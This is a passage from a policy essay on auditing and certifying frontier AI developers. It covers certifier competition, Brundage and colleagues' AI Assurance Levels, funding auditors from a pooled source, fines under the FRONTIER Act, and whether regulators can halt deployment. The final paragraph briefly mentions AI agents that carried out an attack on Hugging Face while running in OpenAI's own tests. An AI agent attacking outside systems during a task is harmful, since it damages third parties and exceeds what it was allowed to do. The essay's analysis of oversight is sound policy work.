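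Competition among certifiers is the weak point of both versions. The same committee warned of a race to the bottom, and the finding that garages passed more cars when they had more rivals suggests the concern was justified. Fathom leaves open whether there should be a single verifier or a competitive market, but it criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would let each developer hire its own auditor.

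Brundage and colleagues put more weight on how deeply auditors can look. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
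- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An AI certificate issued today would therefore rest on an audit that a determined company could fool, as Nissan's foremen fooled theirs for decades. Audits would still be useful, since most failings don't involve a conspiracy, but the threat of revocation would most affect developers that are careless and honest about it. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, so they have a stake in the subject, but they are frank about how much the methods need to improve.

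In 2025 the industry group TechNet argued that California should build on established bodies such as ISO instead of creating new ones, and cited the state's air regulator and motor vehicle department as agencies that had done so successfully. Established bodies do have appeals procedures and decades of practice. But both state agencies can penalise companies themselves, so their success is weak evidence about a standard that no regulator enforces, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

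BSA, a trade association for software companies, made a related complaint in August 2026 that California was building a system for verifiers before working out where verification is needed. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that other assurance professions took decades to develop, usually after market failures and crises. If California waits and AI auditing takes as long, auditors won't be ready until well after the models they were meant to check are released.

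The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that made employers audit AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change their behaviour much. The paper treats this as a problem of design and describes eight things that would make assessment effective. Still, the law is a discouraging example, and one of the few cases in which a government has already compelled audits of AI. It involved no certificate that could be revoked, so it doesn't show whether the threat of losing one would have helped.

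### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool has the strongest support, because the Gujarat researchers tested it, along with random rechecks, in a randomised experiment. Anthropic's policy framework suggests pooled or government funding for evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, since paying for one investigation a month on the scale of METR's would cost each lab about $4.8m a year in computing, or 0.007% of Anthropic's revenue.

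The supply of auditors is a harder problem. Assigning auditors at random would make little difference with three auditors and five labs. The same teams would keep returning to the same companies, a pattern associated with fewer reported violations in the study of supplier factories. Rechecking, however, might be easier than it was in Gujarat. A chimney's smoke changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can repeat the first team's tests on it. Repeat tests would also strengthen the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, a body with the power to revoke accreditation. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification too, but that made little difference until somebody checked their readings.

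Khan suggests that a government team would be simpler and, with only about five labs to examine, could be faster and more independent than a new private inspection industry. Public inspectors don't lose a client when they report a violation, but they can still be lenient, as they were with the nursing homes.

Graduated sanctions have worked elsewhere when officials used them, as under the Clean Air Act, and have failed when officials didn't. Their size also has to suit the company. The FRONTIER Act's top fine is $1m a day, while Anthropic earns about $186m a day. In the illustration, a developer could withhold records for a month, pay $30m in fines, and still be better off than a rival that spent $57m on waiting.

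Purchasing rules have had mixed results. Greek firms that needed ISO 14001 for public contracts mostly adopted it only on paper, while Chinese firms complied more when their customers checked. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. The evidence suggests this would work only if the departments buying AI could tell a good audit from a bad one and acted on the findings.

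No study has isolated the effect of publishing findings, though IOI's customers left after RSPO made its decision public. Two weeks after METR published its report, Senator Blumenthal responded by sending OpenAI seven questions, including whether it had restricted the inquiry, and calling for compulsory audits. His letter isn't a penalty, but a private audit report would not have prompted it.

There is no comparable test of liability that depends on certified status, and the arithmetic above is a reason not to start by giving certified developers immunity. A safer design would keep ordinary liability and let courts treat revocation as evidence of carelessness. Developers would then have a legal reason to keep their certificates, but a certificate would not excuse carelessness.

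The most familiar remedy is a regulator with the power to halt deployment. Fortune (2026) argues for licensed IVOs by comparing AI with aircraft, since Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. But an aviation regulator can ground the plane, and AI proposals differ on whether a regulator should have similar power. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, as Khan reads it, a federal body would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Amodei's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release.

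The older cases suggest that officials would rarely use such a power against a model already in wide use, and that they would do better to phase one out, as Google did with Symantec's certificates. The threat to stop a model before release looks more credible. But blocking release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, some of them on an internal model. A power to halt deployment would also need to cover developers' in-house use of their models, as the FRONTIER Act's orders could.
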